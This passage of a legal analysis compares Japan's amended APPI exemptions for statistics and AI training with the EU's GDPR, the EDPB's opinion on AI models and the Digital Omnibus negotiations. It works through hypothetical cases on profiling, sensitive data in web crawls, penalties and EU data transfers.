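Suppose a developer trains a general model of shopping habits on pooled purchase records. The developer meets every condition of the exemption, and the model contains no individual's details. An insurer buys the model and enters the purchase history of a woman applying for life insurance. The result suggests that she has diabetes, so the insurer raises her premium.

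The limits on the training data do not help her, because the model is no longer personal information. The insurer must still follow the ordinary rules when it handles her purchase history, which is personal information. But under the Commission's general guidelines, information that merely hints at a sensitive fact, such as the guidelines' example of buying a religious book, is not itself sensitive. The insurer may therefore be able to collect a list of her purchases without the special consent it would need for her medical history.

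Members of the Diet raised the same concern about hiring, credit, refusals to do business and personalized pricing, and asked whether Japan needed a general rule on profiling. The government answered that existing law would deal with abuses, citing Article 19 of the APPI and the laws against discrimination in each sector. Article 19 forbids using personal information in ways that could encourage or lead to unlawful or unjust acts, and the government said it could cover the development or use of AI that leads to unlawful discrimination.

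There is a good argument for leaving much of this to sector laws, because one rule might suit neither insurers, who have to distinguish between higher and lower risks, nor employers, who usually have no good reason to guess an applicant's illnesses. Article 19 should also work fairly well where another law already forbids the decision, but it offers much less where no law does. The woman would then have to show that a higher premium based on a probably correct guess was "unjust", and she may not know that the insurer made the guess.

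A surcharge is also unlikely in her case. A breach of Article 19 can lead to one only if a business gives information to a third party who is likely to break the law or discriminate unjustly, or uses it at that party's request. An insurer that uses the model for its own decisions does neither. The two committees asked for further study of profiling rules but set no deadline.

### The three-year review and the Commission's resources

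When opposition members called the surcharge too low and too narrow, the government replied that a first attempt had to be a "small start". It promised to examine the amount and the conditions in a review that the Act requires every three years after it takes effect. Watanabe expects that review to also consider security failures, profiling and collective actions.

The Diet's lower house committee asked the government to avoid discouraging businesses too much with the surcharge. The upper house committee omitted this request and asked for continued study of both the surcharge's amount and the conditions that limit it, based on how the Commission uses its powers.

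If the main body of the Act takes effect in 2028, the first review will be due around 2031. The Commission began the current review in November 2023, and its main results may not apply until July 2028, almost five years later. At the same pace, a surcharge for poor security resulting from the 2031 review would take effect in about 2036.

The government says it will judge the system partly by how many notices companies publish under the exemption and how often the Commission gives guidance, recommendations or orders. These figures are hard to interpret. If the Commission issues only two orders in three years, companies may be obeying the law, or the Commission may be missing most violations. Random inspections of some recipients would help show which is true, because they would also reach companies that nobody has complained about.

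The Commission's staff of about 240 also has to supervise ordinary businesses, public bodies and the use of national identity numbers. The amendment adds surcharge cases, in which officials will have to trace payments and defend their calculations against companies with experienced lawyers.

The Commission's annual review of its publicity programme, *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (2026), includes some budget figures. The programme pays for videos, advertising and talks, not investigations, but it affects enforcement because the Commission relies partly on complaints. In a 2025 survey, only about 20% of people knew roughly what the APPI contains. In a survey of small and medium-sized businesses, about 40% said they did not know how to handle personal information properly. For these businesses, clear guidance may prevent more violations than the threat of a surcharge.

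The Commission's publicity budget for the 2026 financial year is 119.9 million yen, about three quarters of the 157.5 million yen it requested and only four times what the developer in the example earned from one sale. It has asked for 256.9 million yen for 2027 but may again receive less than it requested. It plans to explain the amendment with help from other ministries and the national consumer affairs centre.

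## How the exemptions compare with EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, treats consent as only one of several grounds for using personal data. In October 2026, EU governments also agreed to seek changes that would make AI training easier. Press coverage has sometimes misread EU law by presenting Japan as giving up consent while the EU defends it. The two laws differ more in how they treat sensitive data and in what people can do about a use they dislike.

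### When the GDPR requires consent

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. A company training an AI model will usually rely on *legitimate interests* (Article 6(1)(f)). The company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh that interest.

Suppose a supermarket in Lyon wants to share purchase histories with a developer that forecasts spending by district. It could argue that district totals are not enough for the forecasts, and that coded histories on a secure server put shoppers at little risk. If a data protection authority later disagreed about the risk, the sharing would have been unlawful from the start. A Japanese supermarket using the sharing exemption does not have to make this assessment, but it must meet fixed conditions, such as the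 publication duty.

The APPI has no general legitimate-interests clause like Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. One contributor to the Commission's 2025 consultation proposed adding one, arguing that a strict reading of a closed list of exceptions can block uses that people need. Another warned that businesses would interpret "legitimate interests" broadly, and said wider exceptions would need a right to object like the GDPR's. The Diet adopted neither the clause nor a general right to object.

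Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, such as data revealing a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. This holds even when the balance of interests favours the use. The exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

The EU also defines health data more broadly than Japan does. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the medicines need no prescription. Japan does not treat information that only suggests an illness as sensitive, so an online order for a cold remedy could fall under the strict rule in the EU but the ordinary rule in Japan.

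Article 9 has an exception for statistics too, but it applies only where EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards. In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows an organisation to use health data without consent for research or statistics if the work requires the data and the organisation's interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. A German company that meets these conditions can therefore already do some of what the sharing exemption will allow.

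The EU has also adopted a regulation for medical records, the European Health Data Space Regulation. From 2029 it will let companies train algorithms on patients' records without consent, provided they have a permit and work in a secure environment. Patients will be able to opt out. These rules are much closer to Japan's Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act than to the APPI exemption.

### Statistics in the two laws

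Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR generally stops a company from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected them for, but treats statistics as compatible. Article 89 adds safeguards, including a requirement that the company use data that no longer identify anyone if it can produce its statistics that way. Japan's rule on removing names is weaker, because it applies only to names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete.

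These provisions do not give a new recipient a legal basis, so the developer that receives the Lyon supermarket's records still needs one under Article 6. The Japanese exemption, by contrast, lifts both the purpose limit and the consent rule.

Recital 162, in the GDPR's preamble, explains what a statistical purpose is. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind anyone by themselves.

| | Recital 162 | Article 2(13) of the APPI |
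|---|---|---|
| Result | Aggregate data, not personal data | Trends or properties of the whole, not information about an individual |
| Later use of the result | Not to support measures or decisions about a particular person | No express limit |
| Use of the original data | Not to support such measures or decisions | Other articles limit it to the announced work |
| Further filter | EU or national law may add detail | Commission rules must list the activity as low-risk |

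The two laws differ little on the first row. Japan's "information about an individual" covers browsing logs linked to a cookie ID, and the GDPR's "personal data" usually does too.

The second row matters for the credit model, whose status under Article 2(13) is unsettled. Under Recital 162, however, the model could hardly count as statistics, because lenders use it to make decisions about individual applicants. The contributor who wanted Japan to ban measures and decisions about individuals was in effect asking for the EU's wording.

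However, people use general chatbots for many purposes, including comparing job applicants. If such uses counted against the developer under that wording, hardly any general-purpose model would have a statistical purpose. EU developers therefore have good reason to rely on legitimate interests instead, so the statistical provisions matter less for AI in Europe than the new definition will in Japan.

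### When a model counts as anonymous

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Ireland's authority had asked the board when a model counts as anonymous, how developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

The Board answered that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely to let anyone identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it, according to GRIP's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*. Authorities judge each model separately. They also draw on older EU guidance about anonymisation, as Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains. The EDPB secretariat's slides (2025) summarise that guidance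 as a choice between a full analysis of the identification risk and three criteria: whether someone could single a person out, link records about them, or infer facts about them.

This resembles Japan's condition that no link to a particular person remains, but the EU has said more about which attacks count. Its test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost and time. If Japan applied its more lenient standard for anonymised information, a model might meet the condition even if a specialist laboratory could identify people from it, as long as no one else could. In the EU, the result would depend on how likely a laboratory was to try.

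The tests also have different consequences. Suppose a developer trains a model on public posts, and the model later repeats one patient's diagnosis. In the EU, the model contains personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis for keeping and offering it and must respond to the patient's requests about her data, though training the model may still have been lawful. In Japan, the model would fall outside the definition of statistics creation, so, on a strict reading, the developer never had an exemption for collecting the post containing the diagnosis.

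A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the Opinion does not cover sensitive data, profiling or the compatibility of purposes. Those are among the hardest questions for anyone training on posts about illness. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, notes that companies welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI development but had hoped for more practical solutions.

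### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Its proposed Article 88c would have created an explicit legitimate-interest basis for developing and operating AI, and its proposed Article 9(2)(k) would have created an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in training material. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both.

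National governments were divided. In written comments to the Council of the EU (2026), where those governments negotiate, Latvia objected in March that a sensitive-data exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Japan's definition avoids that objection because it does not mention AI. In April the governments opposed Article 88c, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe noted that they went further than the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor, which had supported the rule on condition that it included safeguards.

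Six months later the article returned as Article 88bis. The governments' ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October 2026 but agreed on a text on 21 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

Under the EU proposal described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. They would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights and, whatever their legal basis, provide safeguards and a right to object. Training material could contain only incidental, residual sensitive data. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

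In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, the privacy group noyb (2026) argues that the agreement would make AI processing automatically lawful and that the added safeguards would apply even without it. The first claim seems too strong if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen says it does. But companies do that balancing themselves, and an express mention of AI would make it harder for an authority to reject the result. The second claim is largely right for companies that rely on legitimate interests, because the GDPR already gives people a right to object to such processing.

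Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. This seems to conflict with noyb's statement that Germany supported the change, but Germany's reported complaints were mainly about trade secrets and cookies, so its vote does not show that it opposed the AI rule.

According to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the European Commission had wanted to narrow. It added an article on pseudonymised data instead. According to Cornelißen, coded purchase histories would not be personal data for a developer that received them and could not identify the shoppers. They would become personal data again if the developer gave them to someone who could.

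Japan's exemption is stricter than EU law on this point. Its ban on passing records on also applies to recipients, even if they cannot tell whom the records are about.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October. EU leaders had wanted a deal on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), but the Parliament's timetable rules that out for this one.

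### One crawl under both laws

The table compares how Japanese law, once the exemption is in force, and the current GDPR apply to a hypothetical example. A firm in Tokyo and another in Berlin each copy public posts to train a general language model. Both collect a woman's blog about her breast cancer and her cousin's post about the same illness.

| | Tokyo firm, APPI | Berlin firm, GDPR |
|---|---|---|
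| Legal basis | A specified purpose, plus the collection exemption for sensitive information | Legitimate interests, if the balance favours the firm |
| Her own blog | Allowed | Probably allowed, because she made the illness public |
| Her cousin's post | Allowed if the firm meets the conditions | No clear exception |
| Information to her | Public notice before collection | Individual notice, or public information if that would take disproportionate effort |
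| Objection without proof of a violation | No general right | Yes, for reasons specific to her situation |
| Penalty for collecting without a valid basis | Possible order, but apparently no surcharge | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The cousin's post is the Berlin firm's biggest problem because of a 2023 Court of Justice ruling. The court held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under Article 9 of the GDPR. Taken literally, the ruling would make it almost impossible to crawl the web for training data.

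The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more lenient in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. It reasoned that for other people mentioned in a post, the ban takes effect only when they ask the company to remove the information. This was one national court's decision in urgent proceedings, so the Berlin firm cannot safely rely on it.

The firm's position would be clearer under the Council's text. It could keep crawling, but would have to delete the cousin's post if it found it. Japan's Commission told OpenAI something similar in 2023, so EU governments are moving towards the position Japan held before its 2026 law. Japan's new exemption might cover a researcher who deliberately looked for posts by people with depression, which the Council's exception would not do because it covers only stray data.

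The two laws differ less than they seem to in how people are informed. The Berlin firm can hardly write to everyone its crawler finds, so it would probably publish a notice too. But the woman can do more under EU law once she has read it. If she objects, the firm must stop using her data unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. Her objection becomes largely theoretical once the firm has trained the model, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues.

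The penalties differ most. If the Berlin firm had a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €80 million, even if it had earned nothing from the posts. Japan's surcharge, where it applies at all, is limited to the amount a company gained.

### Data that arrive from the EU

In January 2019 the European Commission adopted an *adequacy decision* for Japan. It found that Japan protects personal data to a level essentially equivalent to the EU's, so companies can send data there without special contracts or permits. The finding depends partly on *supplementary rules*, extra duties that Japan's Commission imposes on businesses receiving data from the EU. In April 2025 the Japanese Commission's secretariat explained that these rules apply in addition to the APPI and its guidelines, and also cover data from the United Kingdom.

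The supplementary rules fill gaps between the two laws. For example, a Japanese business must treat data from the EU about sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive information. It must also record how it obtained the data and use them only for the purpose for which it received them.

The rule on purposes could conflict with the sharing exemption. Suppose a hotel in Paris sends guests' records to its parent company in Tokyo to manage bookings, and the parent wants to give the records to an AI developer. Article 30-2(5) lifts the APPI's own limit on purposes but does not clearly lift the supplementary rule. On a strict reading, the parent can use the records only to manage bookings.

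The GDPR already treats statistics as compatible with the original purpose, so there is a persuasive argument that the guests lose nothing if the parent company uses their data to produce a table of average stays by nationality. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps hotels decide which guests to refuse, because that would not count as statistics under Recital 162.

The secretariat's 2025 explanation supports keeping the extra duties, but it predates the amendment and does not address the exemptions. The Commission could follow the Diet committees' requests for consistency with the GDPR by excluding decisions about individuals from the exemptions, at least for data from the EU. Until the Commission decides, the hotel group would be wise to keep its European records out of exempt transfers. It should be able to find them because it has to record where they came from.

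If the Tokyo firm scrapes a German patient's blog directly from the web, no European company has transferred anything under the adequacy decision, so the supplementary rules probably do not apply. The GDPR itself might apply, because it covers firms outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Whether crawling for training data counts as monitoring is unsettled.

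The European Commission must monitor Japanese law and can suspend, amend or repeal the decision if protection falls too far. It must also review the decision at least every four years. It finished its first review in April 2023, so the next is due in 2027, before the latest date on which the exemptions can take effect. The Commission will probably be more concerned about the loss of the right to object than about the absence of consent, because the GDPR often does not require consent either. Someone in Paris could object to the use of her medical history for statistics, but could no longer do so once it had been transferred to Tokyo.
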